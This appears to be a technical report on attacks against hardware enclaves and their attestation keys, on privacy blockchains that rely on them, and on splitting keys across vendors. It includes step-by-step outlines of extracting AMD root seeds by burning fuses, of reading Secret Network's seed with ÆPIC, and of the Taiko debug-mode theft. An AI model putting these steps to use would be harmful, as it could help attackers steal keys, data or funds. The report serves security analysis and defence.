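"Host control" in this table means control of the server's operating system or hypervisor. The table leaves out Mior, whose effects are similar to Fabricked's.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | SEV-SNP | Host control and brief access to a memory module | Forged attestation | Yes |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Host control and physical access | SGX data, forged SEV-SNP attestation | No |
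| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | Host control and physical access | SGX attestation key | No |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA indirectly | Host control and physical access | Intel attestation keys, a program's signing key on SEV-SNP | No |
| DDRop | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Host control and brief physical access | TDX data and forged TDX attestation, less on SEV-SNP | No |
| TDXRay | TDX, with related AMD processors listed | Host control | Patterns of memory use | No general fix, but careful programming helps |
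| Heckler | TDX and SEV-SNP | Host control | Control over programs in the virtual machine | Yes, in Linux |
| Attested TLS relay | Any vendor's enclaves using a vulnerable design | A position on the network, often with a leaked private key | Secrets sent to the enclave | A different protocol design |
| ÆPIC | SGX | Host control | Enclave data, including keys | Yes |
| StackWarp | SEV-SNP | Host control | Keys and control over programs | Yes |
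| Fabricked | SEV-SNP | Control of host and firmware | Enclave data, forged attestation | Yes |

Resharing works against ÆPIC and Fabricked because a lab can patch those flaws before it reshares. It doesn't work against TEE.fail or DDRop because the weaknesses they exploit remain open on both Intel and AMD hardware, so an attacker who can return to both servers can steal the new shares too.

### Whether physical access should count

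Intel and AMD consider interposer attacks outside their threat models. Intel did not plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, because its server memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against an attacker with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to TEE.fail and says the company plans no mitigation. Both companies gave similar answers about DDRop.

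Intel can point out that this limit is not new, and it cites its own 2021 technical paper, available as *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025). But that paper also treats eavesdropping, tampering and replay as threats to the messages that keep SGX memory consistent across processors. It recommends encryption with integrity protection for those messages, which is a stronger defence than Intel uses for memory itself.

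De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own servers. DDRop requires one brief visit to install the interposer, and the attacker can do the rest through software. The researchers suggest that a technician or contractor could install it, someone could tamper with the hardware before delivery, or a government could order access. Schneier also argues that enclaves are meant to protect against attackers with physical access.

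The vendors' documents state the limit, but customers who buy an enclave to avoid trusting the cloud provider still have to trust it. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that servers are in secure locations or accepting only specific processors. Both measures reduce the risk from outsiders, but the customer must still trust whoever runs the building. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

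### A split over SGX, SEV-SNP and Nitro

Signal's SVR3 used this split, with SGX at Microsoft, SEV-SNP at Google and Nitro at AWS. Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop each affect both SGX and SEV-SNP, though DDRop does less damage to SEV-SNP. BadRAM, WireTap, ÆPIC, StackWarp and Fabricked each affect only one of the three. None of these eight has a published version that breaks Nitro.

An attacker trying to read the enclaves directly would need equipment in both Microsoft's and Google's data centres. A corrupt technician at one company would normally have access only to that company's data centres. Someone who tampered with memory modules supplied to both companies might reach both sets of enclaves. A government that could compel both companies might too. The two clouds may also use different generations of memory, so a device designed for one might not work in the other.

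An attacker who can forge attestation may not need to enter a data centre. They can produce false evidence on a server they own, then ask a genuine enclave to send data to that server. Signal's enclaves share data with new servers that run the same code, so an insider who could add servers might pass off a compromised SGX machine as legitimate. They might do the same with SEV-SNP by using Battering RAM on an older AMD server, if the existing enclaves still accepted that model.

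The enclaves could block this by checking who owns the new server. *TEE Anchor* describes an AMD option that ties attestation evidence to a particular cloud provider, and proposes a way to do the same for both Intel and AMD. Neither method would stop a malicious provider from attacking its own servers.

In SVR3, an attacker who broke the SGX and SEV-SNP domains would still face Nitro's limit on guesses. But if a lab let any two domains rebuild its key, the same attacker would have the whole key. Replacing SGX with TDX would not help, because TEE.fail and DDRop affect both.

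DDRop can suppress individual writes, not just whole pages, so it might also bypass the guess limit inside a domain by stopping an enclave from recording a guess. De Meulemeester and colleagues did not demonstrate this against SVR3.

Researchers know less about how well Nitro would resist physical attacks. They can buy Intel and AMD servers and attach equipment to them, but they can only rent access to AWS's servers. This may explain the shortage of published physical attacks on Nitro as much as the quality of its design does. Signal used Nitro servers without memory encryption, where an AWS insider might be able to read the data directly by probing the memory, without needing an attack like TEE.fail.

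Trail of Bits notes that Nitro customers also have to assume AWS's hypervisor works correctly. A serious flaw in it could expose every Nitro enclave without affecting SGX or SEV-SNP in the other clouds.

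## When a vendor's signing keys are stolen or its cooperation compelled

Someone who steals the right key from a chip or its vendor can forge attestation statements that pass every signature check, and a government can do the same by forcing the vendor to help. Researchers have extracted keys from individual Intel and AMD chips several times. No theft of the top root key of Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or AWS is publicly known.

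### From a fused secret to a signed statement

Intel burns two secrets into tiny fuses in each processor. Intel says it removes all traces of one of them, the Root Seal Key, after manufacturing. It keeps a copy of the other, the Provisioning Root Key, according to Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*. Attestation depends on this second secret:

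1. The processor derives a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from the Provisioning Root Key and the machine's patch level.
2. Intel derives the same PCK from its own copy and issues a certificate for it.
3. An enclave signed by Intel uses the PCK to certify an attestation key.
4. Another enclave, normally also signed by Intel, uses the attestation key to sign statements.

A server with several processors generates a shared set of root keys after delivery, then sends Intel a copy when it registers.

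AMD's chain is shorter. Each chip derives a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) from its 256-bit root seed and uses that key to sign statements directly. AMD certifies the VCEK through an intermediate key for the product family. The AMD Root Key is at the top of the chain, and AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) states that each product has its own root key.

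The VCEK depends on the firmware's version number, which runs from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the root seed belongs to version 255, hashing it once gives the seed for version 254, and so on down. Firmware at version 3 receives a seed that the chip has hashed 252 times. It can hash that seed again to get the seed for version 2, but it can't reverse the hash to get the one for version 4. AMD added this scheme because its earlier enclaves used one unchanging key. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) analysed that older design, in which an attacker could install old firmware, exploit it to copy the key and forge statements for any version.

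Cloud providers can use a different AMD key, the VLEK. According to enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*, AMD derives this key from a seed it keeps for each provider, not from a secret in the chip.

NVIDIA's chain also starts from a key in each chip, while a Nitro statement has a single signature chain to the AWS root.

### What a thief gains at each level

| Stolen secret | What the thief can forge | How to stop it |
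|---|---|---|
| One machine's PCK or VCEK | Statements from that machine at one patch level | Revoke the certificate, or require a newer patch level if the thief can't steal the new key |
| The root secret of one chip | Statements from that chip at any patch level | Reject the chip |
| AMD's VLEK seed for one cloud provider | Statements from that provider's AMD machines | Replace the seed and reject the old certificates |
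| A vendor's stored copies of chip secrets | Statements from any machine in the store | Reject or replace every affected chip |
| A vendor's top root key | Statements from any number of invented machines | Replace the root in every verifier |

Even the first theft, of a single PCK, can make any computer pass as a genuine enclave. If a key broker accepts every genuine Intel platform, an attacker can fool it as easily with one PCK as with Intel's root key. Higher-level keys matter more when a verifier accepts only particular machines or can revoke stolen identities quickly.

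AMD uses a separate root key for each product, which limits the damage somewhat. A thief with one product's root key could not use it to certify fake machines of another product.

### Keys that sign firmware and microcode

Vendors sign firmware and microcode, the low-level code that controls a processor, with different keys from the attestation root. Someone who steals the attestation root can impersonate an enclave but can't read one already running on an honest server. With a stolen firmware-signing key, a thief can replace the code that protects enclaves on any server where they can install the new code. They may then be able to read those enclaves or copy the server's attestation keys.

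The malicious firmware could go undetected in an AMD statement, because the VCEK depends on the firmware's version number, not its contents. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) discusses a design that would also base the key on a hash of the firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key. But AMD could no longer issue several releases under one security version, and customers would lose a feature that lets newer firmware produce keys for older versions.

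Intel's code-signing keys also affect attestation. Only enclaves that Intel has signed may use the PCK, so someone with the signing key could write an enclave that copies the PCK from any SGX server they control.

Attackers can sometimes get around a vendor's signature checks without stealing its signing key. In February 2025, AMD (2025) disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw Google researchers found in how its processors check microcode signatures. It let a malicious host load microcode that AMD had never signed. heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* lists four affected generations of server processor, from the EPYC 7001 to the EPYC 9004, and AMD added Zen 5 to the affected products in April. AMD released updates with higher security version numbers, so verifiers can reject machines that lack the fix.

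### Keys taken from Intel machines

The Foreshadow (2018) and SGAxe (2020) attacks used flaws in Intel processors to read attestation keys from SGX memory. Stolen keys remain useful if a service accepts outdated machines. In *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, researchers extracted attestation keys from an outdated PC and used them to study how a Blu-ray player's enclave received its disc keys. They then extracted the disc keys, which could let anyone decrypt the films.

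TEE.fail reached one level higher in 2025, when Chuang and colleagues took a PCK from a fully updated server.

On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the security firm Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted an SGX Root Provisioning Key, one of the secrets fused into an Intel chip. The word "root" caused some confusion, because the key belongs to a single chip and is not the one at the top of Intel's certificate chain. Intel (2024) replied that the extracted key was still encrypted and that the only affected platforms with SGX were Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, which are low-cost PC processors. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* described the key as unusable because nobody could decrypt it.

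That protection weakened on 31 March 2026, when Ermolov announced that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key, which decrypts these secrets. CyberMaterial's *Intel Faces SGX Vulnerability Concerns* reports his earlier statement that all chips of the same microarchitecture share this key. The key alone doesn't expose all of those chips, because a thief would still have to extract the encrypted secret from each one.

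Intel (2026) said that the problem affected only Gemini Lake platforms, not TDX. It added a reference to a security advisory in its attestation service and called the change informational, so an operator whose policy still accepts Gemini Lake chips may have to exclude them itself.

### Root seeds taken from AMD chips

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) described how researchers took control of the security processor in AMD's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips by briefly changing the supply voltage to cause an error as it started. They then extracted signing secrets. On systems with SEV-SNP, they could use the seeds they obtained to produce valid keys for every firmware version. The attack required physical access, but an attacker could carry it out on their own server and use the stolen keys elsewhere.

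Shen and Qin achieved a similar result in 2026 using only software. Their attack works on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP:

1. The attacker installs old firmware and exploits a flaw in how the chip decrypts it. This lets them run their own code on the security processor, but gives them keys only for the oldest firmware version.
2. The chip blocks attempts to read the root seed but still allows that code to burn its fuses. The attacker sets one bit of the seed to 1 and restarts the server.
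3. If the VCEK changes, the bit was 0. If it stays the same, the bit was already 1.
4. The attacker repeats this for all 256 bits.

For a four-bit seed of 1011, only the second restart would change the key. By the end, the attacker has set every bit of the chip's seed to 1, so the chip can no longer produce its original keys. But the attacker knows the original seed and can sign with it on any computer. In a second method, which leaves the seed unchanged, the attacker burns the fingerprint of their own public key into an unused set of fuses, then loads firmware they have signed and labelled as version 255.

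AMD told the researchers in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on first exploiting an earlier flaw. But a lab checking statements remotely is still at risk, because the attacker can use a Milan server they own, and AMD can't change the boot code in chips it has already sold. Requiring a higher minimum version doesn't help either, since the attacker can claim any version, including one AMD has not released. The lab would have to reject Milan altogether or accept only specific chips.

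AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another way to run code on the security processor, this time with physical access. The attack affects server generations from Milan to Turin. AMD released the main server fixes in November and December 2025 and published the bulletin in August 2026. The Milan update did not change the bootloader's version number, so a policy that checks only that number would not distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones. AMD lists a separate platform information bit for the fix.

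### When a government compels the vendor

A government might order a chip vendor to hand over its copy of a machine's secret, certify a fake machine, or sign special firmware for a chosen server. Any of these could lead to a statement with a valid signature. No case of a chip vendor doing any of these things under orders is public, though a secrecy order could keep one hidden.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* raises the possibility that a vendor's signing keys could be stolen. It calls this speculative but argues that Intel and AMD "almost certainly retain the root key material". Johnson and colleagues confirm that Intel retains the provisioning secret. AMD maintains the VLEK seeds and probably also keeps its chips' root seeds or something equivalent, because it issues certificates for firmware that did not exist when it made the chips.

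The essay argues that a government would need both the vendor's keys and the cloud operator's position between the enclave and its users. That is reasonable for spying on a running service. But a key broker that releases keys to any machine with genuine evidence is easier to deceive, because the government can send it a forged request from its own computer.

Special firmware needs more cooperation, since someone has to install it on the target server. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* gives an idea of what such code could do, describing a debugging module for Intel's management engine, a separate controller in Intel platforms. When the module runs, the boot code leaves the engine's fused secrets accessible. The researcher calls this a backdoor but had never found a copy of the module. These secrets are not the SGX keys.

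### Logs, known chips and owner endorsement

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can only add to. If verifiers refuse any certificate or firmware missing from the log, a vendor can't use a false one without leaving a public record of it. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute by publishing every production build, and users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements match a published build.

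A log doesn't prevent misuse, and it exposes misuse only if somebody checks it. Independent observers also have to compare their copies, or the log's operator could show one customer a false version. AMD's certificate service makes this checking difficult. According to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, the service doesn't provide a list of its contents, and callers need to know what they are looking for. An outsider would therefore have trouble noticing a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist.

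A firmware log also depends on accurate measurement. If the hardware reports only a version number, special firmware can use the number of an approved release. The lab may not learn much even from a correct measurement. Google signs the measurements of the boot firmware for its confidential virtual machines and publishes the compiled files, but not the source code, so customers can check that they have the file Google intended to run but can't easily check what it does.

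With chip pinning, the lab records the machines it trusts and rejects all others. This blocks keys stolen from unrelated machines, including the Milan server in the attacker's own lab. The lab should record each machine's public key as well as its identifier, because a thief with the vendor's root key could issue a new certificate that reuses a known identifier. But the PCK and VCEK change after security updates, so the lab must confirm the new key each time. Pinning is also awkward in a public cloud, where the provider may move a workload to another machine. If the provider uses a VLEK, the signature comes from a key derived from the provider's seed rather than the chip's.

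Owner endorsement, such as the feature Intel plans for hosting companies, would prevent a chip vendor from inventing a machine on its own. But the vendor could still use its copy of a real machine's secret to forge a statement that carries an endorsed identifier.

| Protection | Invented machine | Copied secret of an approved machine | Special firmware on an approved machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate log | Exposes it | No help | No help |
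| Firmware log | No help | No help | Exposes it if the hardware reports the contents honestly |
| Pinned chips and keys | Blocks it | No help | No help |
| Owner endorsement | Blocks it unless the owner cooperates | No help | No help, unless the owner refuses to install it |

### What a second vendor adds

Splitting a key across vendors can contain all three kinds of failure, because AMD and AWS don't need Intel's keys to protect their shares. But the split works only if no quorum can be met with one vendor's evidence alone. For each vendor, the lab has to count every share an attacker could get with that vendor's help, and the total must be no more than t.

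The seven brokers described earlier show how easily a design can fail this test. Four use Intel enclaves, two use AMD and one uses Nitro. Under the table's assumptions, a compelled Intel can expose every share in Intel's enclaves if whoever runs the servers helps.

| Rule | Shares within Intel's reach | Shares needed | Does the key stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any four brokers can release the key | 4 | 4 | No |
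| Any five brokers, with fixed members | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Any five, but a genuine Intel enclave can fill any vacancy | 5 or more | 5 | No |
| Any five, releasing shares to any genuine Intel machine | 7 | 5 | No |
| Any five, releasing shares only with the lab's signature as well | 4 | 5 | Yes |

The vacancy rule is a risk when the group reshares its key. If an AMD broker fails and an Intel enclave takes its place, Intel gains a fifth share. The lab can prevent this by reserving each place for one vendor. Nested sharing gives much the same protection if Intel's evidence can only be used to get a share of Intel's part.

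Releasing shares to a serving machine is harder to protect, because even uncompromised AMD and Nitro brokers will release their shares if they accept Intel's attestation of that machine. Also requiring NVIDIA attestation doesn't solve the problem, since TEE.fail bypassed that check too. A signature from the lab helps if it covers the machine's temporary public key and the lab creates it somewhere Intel can't control. Even then, the chosen Intel machine holds the whole key once it starts, so custom firmware there could still expose the key.

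If the lab uses custodians, which never hand over their shares, a compelled vendor can take only the shares held by its own custodians. This limit holds as long as the vendor's evidence alone can't authorise requests to the other custodians.

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and AWS are all US companies, so a split among them protects against an order to one company but not against coordinated orders to several. Each extra order would involve more people who might object or reveal it. A lab worried about US orders in particular would need to use at least one vendor outside the country and give the American vendors too few shares to meet the quorum.

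## Privacy blockchains and the move away from SGX alone

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers, called nodes, keep in agreement. Anyone can read most blockchains, so several projects use enclaves to hide what their users do. These projects are a harsh test of enclaves because they often let anyone run a node, the node operators own the hardware, and every node may hold a copy of the same key.

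Cloud customers are in an easier position than blockchain participants. *Mind the Gap*, by the Ethereum software company Flashbots, points out that a business renting servers from Google has a contract and can take legal action. Blockchain participants are often pseudonymous competitors with only an attestation statement to rely on, and the statement doesn't show where the machine is.

### How one PC exposed Secret Network

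Secret Network is a blockchain that runs programs, called smart contracts, and keeps their inputs and data encrypted. In 2022, the SGX enclave on every node held the same master secret, called the consensus seed, and used it to derive the keys that decrypt users' messages and the contracts' stored data.

The ÆPIC flaw, which let a server's administrator read data from SGX enclaves on some Intel processors, became public on 9 August 2022. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers used it against Secret:

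1. They bought a PC with a vulnerable processor. Inexpensive models were widely available.
2. They followed Secret's ordinary instructions for setting up a node.
3. The PC passed attestation, so its enclave received the seed and saved an encrypted copy on disk.
4. They made the enclave decrypt its copy and used ÆPIC to read the seed.

An attacker needed access to the network only until the PC received the seed, and could then spend months extracting it. Anyone can download a blockchain's encrypted history, so an attacker with the seed could decrypt every private transaction since that version of the chain began. The seed did not let the researchers move other people's funds, although assets that contain secret access codes would have been at risk.

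The PC passed attestation because Intel's service still accepted unpatched machines. Intel gives manufacturers time to distribute an update before rejecting machines that lack it. In this case, Intel had planned to wait until March 2023, seven months after the disclosure, but later moved the date up to 29 November 2022.

The researchers alerted Secret's developers on 3 October. According to Secret Network (2022), the developers blocked all new registrations the next day, then ejected the vulnerable machines on 2 November and deleted their secrets. They also restricted new nodes to server-class hardware and began work on a way to replace the seed.

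A new seed protects only later transactions. Anyone who copied the old seed can still read everything encrypted under it, and nobody can remove those transactions from a public blockchain.

Secret's developers were confident that nobody had done so. Only about 20 vulnerable machines had joined since ÆPIC became public, including the researchers' own, and the developers traced nearly all the others to known participants. But the researchers noted that someone with an existing node could have prepared a copy of the seed for a vulnerable PC without leaving a record on the blockchain. The developers considered this implausible, but the researchers concluded that nobody could know whether it had happened.

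Secret could not tolerate a leak of even one copy of the seed, so its threshold was 0 of n in the notation for shares. If a network has 100 nodes and each independently has a 1% chance of a breach, the chance that at least one leaks the seed is 63%. Phala, another network that uses enclaves, also concluded in its analysis of the case that Secret's privacy depended entirely on its least secure nodes.

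### Physical attacks on the networks in 2025

Secret's restriction to server hardware did not protect it from WireTap, a physical attack on server SGX that researchers published on 30 September 2025. They demonstrated the attack on Secret, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE.

Researchers joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation statement and received its consensus seed, according to Ritual's essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. SecurityWeek reports that forged statements also gave them Phala's keys for contract data, and that the keys they obtained on each network could decrypt contract data across all of it.

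Crust is a storage network, so false proofs are a more obvious danger to it than a leaked master key. Phala (2025) lists faked proofs of storage among the possible results of stealing an attestation key. A Crust node could use them to claim to hold files it doesn't have. According to DePIN Hub's *Crust and Phala-Network Security Clarifications* (2025), Crust replied that the attack requires physical access to specific server hardware and that redundant copies keep users' files safe. But a dishonest node operator already has that access, and redundant copies protect files only if nodes actually store them.

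TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the threat to TDX. Chuang and colleagues used it on BuilderNet, a system run by Flashbots and others that uses TDX machines to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. They showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

Flashbots replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a lab. The live system accepts only approved operators in approved clouds, and it checks their network addresses as well as their attestation. These restrictions are a reasonable defense against outsiders, but they make BuilderNet's security depend on its operators and cloud providers as well as on TDX.

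Chuang and colleagues also obtained Secret's master key by a method that didn't require Intel's attestation keys. They recorded memory traffic from a Secret node, extracted the private key of the node's enclave and used it to get the master key. Better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have stopped this attack.

Before WireTap was published, Secret Network had already stopped admitting new nodes, limited the network to a list of trusted ones and replaced the seed. These measures keep unknown operators out, but each trusted operator's machine still contains the whole seed. A dishonest operator, or an intruder in the operator's server room, could extract it by the method WireTap demonstrates.

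According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a node or began to do so. In a developers' discussion titled *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, one participant argued that SGX still adds security if a system doesn't rely on a single machine or reliably limits physical access. Another replied that this is why the attack "blows up the possibility of permissionless participation".

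### Accepting any vendor or requiring several

Adding enclaves from other vendors can weaken or strengthen a network's secrecy, depending on how the network distributes its key. If it accepts any of several vendors and gives each enclave the whole key, an attacker only has to break the weakest vendor's enclave. The network can instead give each vendor's enclaves only shares of the key and require several vendors to take part, so that an attacker has to break enclaves from more than one vendor.

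Assume, as before, that each vendor carries a 5% yearly risk, and that the vendors' flaws are independent. Accepting enclaves from any of three vendors then raises the yearly chance of losing the key from 5% to 14%, while requiring key shares from any two of the three lowers it to 0.7%.

The same distinction applies to correctness. If the network releases money on a statement from any one type of enclave, an attacker only has to corrupt the weakest type. Requiring several types to report the same result means the attacker has to corrupt all of them.

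A network that accepts enclaves from any vendor can keep running when it has to exclude one vendor's machines, and it lets more people take part. Both benefits appeal to blockchain projects, which may be why it's easy to assume, wrongly, that supporting more kinds of enclave also protects the key better.

### Switching to newer enclaves

Phala responded to WireTap by shutting down its SGX machines and moving to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Its announcement described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, TEE.fail broke TDX attestation with the same kind of equipment as WireTap.

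Phala replaced its enclave technology rather than splitting secrets between vendors, so it still depended on Intel. Adding NVIDIA's GPUs meant that a flaw in either vendor's technology could expose the data. Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of applications that rely on dstack, Phala's software for running programs in TDX. One of these applications was a front end for a language model.

An attacker may not need hardware. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (2026) describes a critical flaw in dcap-qvl, Phala's library for checking Intel attestation. The library did not verify the signature on the data that identifies Intel's genuine signing enclave, so an attacker might have been able to substitute a malicious enclave. Version 0.3.9 fixed the flaw. The *dstack audit* had excluded this library and overlooked parts of dstack's key-management service, and it recommended reviewing both.

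### Splitting the network's key

Phala keeps its master key with what it calls a permissioned set of gatekeepers, and no new ones have joined since it deployed the network. This reduces the number of machines an attacker can target. But unless each gatekeeper holds only a share of the key, which the announcement doesn't claim, an attacker can still get the key by breaking into one of them.

The Aptos blockchain splits the key for a planned feature that hides transactions until they are executed. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of Aptos Encrypted Mempool*, Aptos's validators, the nodes that approve transactions, create the key jointly, and several of them must combine their shares to obtain a decryption key for each round. The design doesn't rely on enclaves, so it depends on the validators' honesty to keep the shares apart.

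Requiring a threshold of nodes to rebuild the key would not have been enough to protect Secret in 2022, because anyone could join the network. Suppose a network had 100 honest nodes and let any third of its nodes rebuild the key. An attacker who registered 50 vulnerable PCs would control a third of the 150 nodes and could rebuild the key. A commenter on the Ritual essay warned about such "sybil" attacks, in which one person joins under many identities. A network that splits its key therefore also has to limit who gets a share, for instance by approving operators or requiring a large deposit.

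Secret would face a further problem because its enclaves also decrypt transactions and contract data to process them. If the nodes held only shares of the master key, an attacker who broke one enclave could no longer decrypt the whole history, but could probably still read whatever that enclave was processing.

Secure multi-party computation would close this gap, but it is slow between distant machines, so a network might reserve it for a few sensitive operations, such as creating and using the master key.

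### Proof of Cloud

Secret, Phala, NEAR, Oasis, Nillion and others launched Proof of Cloud after TEE.fail. Members of the group check that one another's servers are in known data centres. Secret Network's *Secret Labs Response to TEE.fail DDR5 Vulnerability* argues that a physical attack is "effectively impossible" in such data centres.

The Ritual essay is more cautious. It calls the armed guards and biometric locks at the largest providers a substantial barrier, but adds that someone who got past them, perhaps an employee, could carry out the TEE.fail attack in about 15 minutes.

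Only the most basic level of Proof of Cloud is in operation. People verify each processor individually, which doesn't scale well, and outsiders can't yet search the register of approved hardware. The group plans to add a cryptographic level and continuous monitoring but has deployed neither.

The cryptographic level builds on a Flashbots protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which works roughly as follows:

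1. The cloud provider vouches for a key in the server's TPM, a security module that records what software the server started. The TPM can use this key only if the server started with approved software.
2. The enclave includes a fingerprint of the TPM's public key in its Intel attestation statement.
3. A verifier sends fresh random numbers to both and receives two signed statements.
4. The verifier checks the fingerprint and compares the software measurements that appear in both statements.

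This should expose someone who runs an enclave at home and borrows a TPM statement from a cloud server. But Flashbots assumes that the processor's attestation key is secure, so it's less clear how well the protocol would resist an attacker who had stolen such a key and also rented a server in an approved cloud.

Flashbots has a prototype that runs on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD SEV-SNP lacks the matching measurement registers, so the protocol would need a workaround on that platform. Intel's planned ownership endorsement is simpler and shows which provider owns a processor, but it gives no assurance about the software on the host.

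Secret already relies on Microsoft to vouch for machines hosted on Azure. Those machines can join without individual approval, while others must be on the approved list or be voted in by the network. Flashbots notes that the TEE.fail paper also mentions forging statements from Azure's TPMs, but says a forged statement alone would not pass BuilderNet's address checks.

Proof of Cloud requires both the chip vendor and someone who vouches for the location before it approves a machine, which makes it harder to join with a false identity. But an approved Secret node still receives the whole seed, and each additional cloud provider adds more buildings where someone could steal it. Flashbots acknowledges that the customer still trusts the provider for physical security and aims only to make that trust explicit.

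### Pairing an enclave with a cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a computer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The check relies on mathematics instead of a chip vendor's key, so a flaw in an enclave doesn't affect it.

Taiko, a network that processes transactions and records the results on Ethereum, can combine SGX with zero-knowledge proofs. OpenZeppelin's *Taiko Shasta Protocol Re-Audit* describes a component that can require a proof of each kind before it accepts a result, in which case an attacker has to defeat both.

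In June 2026 an attacker exploited the SGX part and stole about $1.7 million, a figure Taiko confirmed according to The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit*. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to two mistakes, neither of which involved a hardware flaw:

- Someone had published the private key for signing Taiko's enclave software on GitHub, a site for sharing code.
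- Taiko's attestation check did not reject enclaves in debug mode, which leaves their memory readable.

The attacker used the leaked key to start the approved program in debug mode. The program's measurement stayed the same, so Taiko registered the enclave as genuine. The attacker then copied the enclave's signing key from memory and signed false results, and Taiko's contracts on Ethereum released the money.

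It's unclear whether Taiko required a zero-knowledge proof at the time. Requiring an independent proof of the same result should have stopped the theft, because the transactions behind it never took place.

This approach protects correctness but not secrecy. Whoever creates the proof has to see the private data, so a zero-knowledge proof could not have kept Secret's seed from leaking.

### Which designs require several vendors

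Unlike Signal's SVR3, none of these networks splits its key across enclaves from different vendors, which may be partly because of the effort involved. *TEE-as-Verifier for BitVM-style bridges* describes Stax, a proposed link between Bitcoin and another network. Stax relies on AWS Nitro by default and leaves checks by several vendors to a later phase. The paper describes this as weaker than a procedure that requires many parties to all take part, and gives as the reason for the choice that one person is building the project.

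| Design | What secrecy or correctness depends on | Any or several? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Network | Every approved node, each with the whole seed in Intel SGX | Any node, one vendor |
| Phala | Intel TDX and NVIDIA for programs, gatekeepers for the master key | Two vendors in series, with no sign of a split master key |
| Crust, as attacked in 2025 | Each node's SGX evidence | Any node, one vendor |
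| BuilderNet | Each approved operator's TDX machine | Any approved operator, one vendor |
| Proof of Cloud | The chip vendor and whoever vouches for the location | Both to approve a machine, but any approved machine can then hold a whole key |
| Taiko, if it demands both proofs | An SGX enclave and a zero-knowledge proof | Both, for correctness only |
| Aptos | A quorum of validators | Several validators, no enclaves |
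| Stax | AWS Nitro | One vendor, with others planned |

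## What research on design diversity says about independent failure

Long before enclaves existed, engineers were asking whether separately built systems fail independently. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

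Like splitting a key across vendors, the method assumes that failures are independent. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove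 the same faults from all of them.

The researchers then ran each program on one million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases.

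To rule out chance, they calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of joint failures, n is the number of cases and P is the probability of a joint failure if the programs are independent. The result was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Keeping the programmers apart did not prevent these faults because they came from misunderstanding the mathematics. The common faults appeared at both universities.

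Majority voting still reduced failures on average. A single program failed about 7 times in 10,000 cases, and a group of three failed about 0.4 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about 0.01 times. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The average improvement therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular group will be more reliable than a single program.

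### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the program was too small, the testing inadequate and the student programmers' methods too casual. In their own experiment, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

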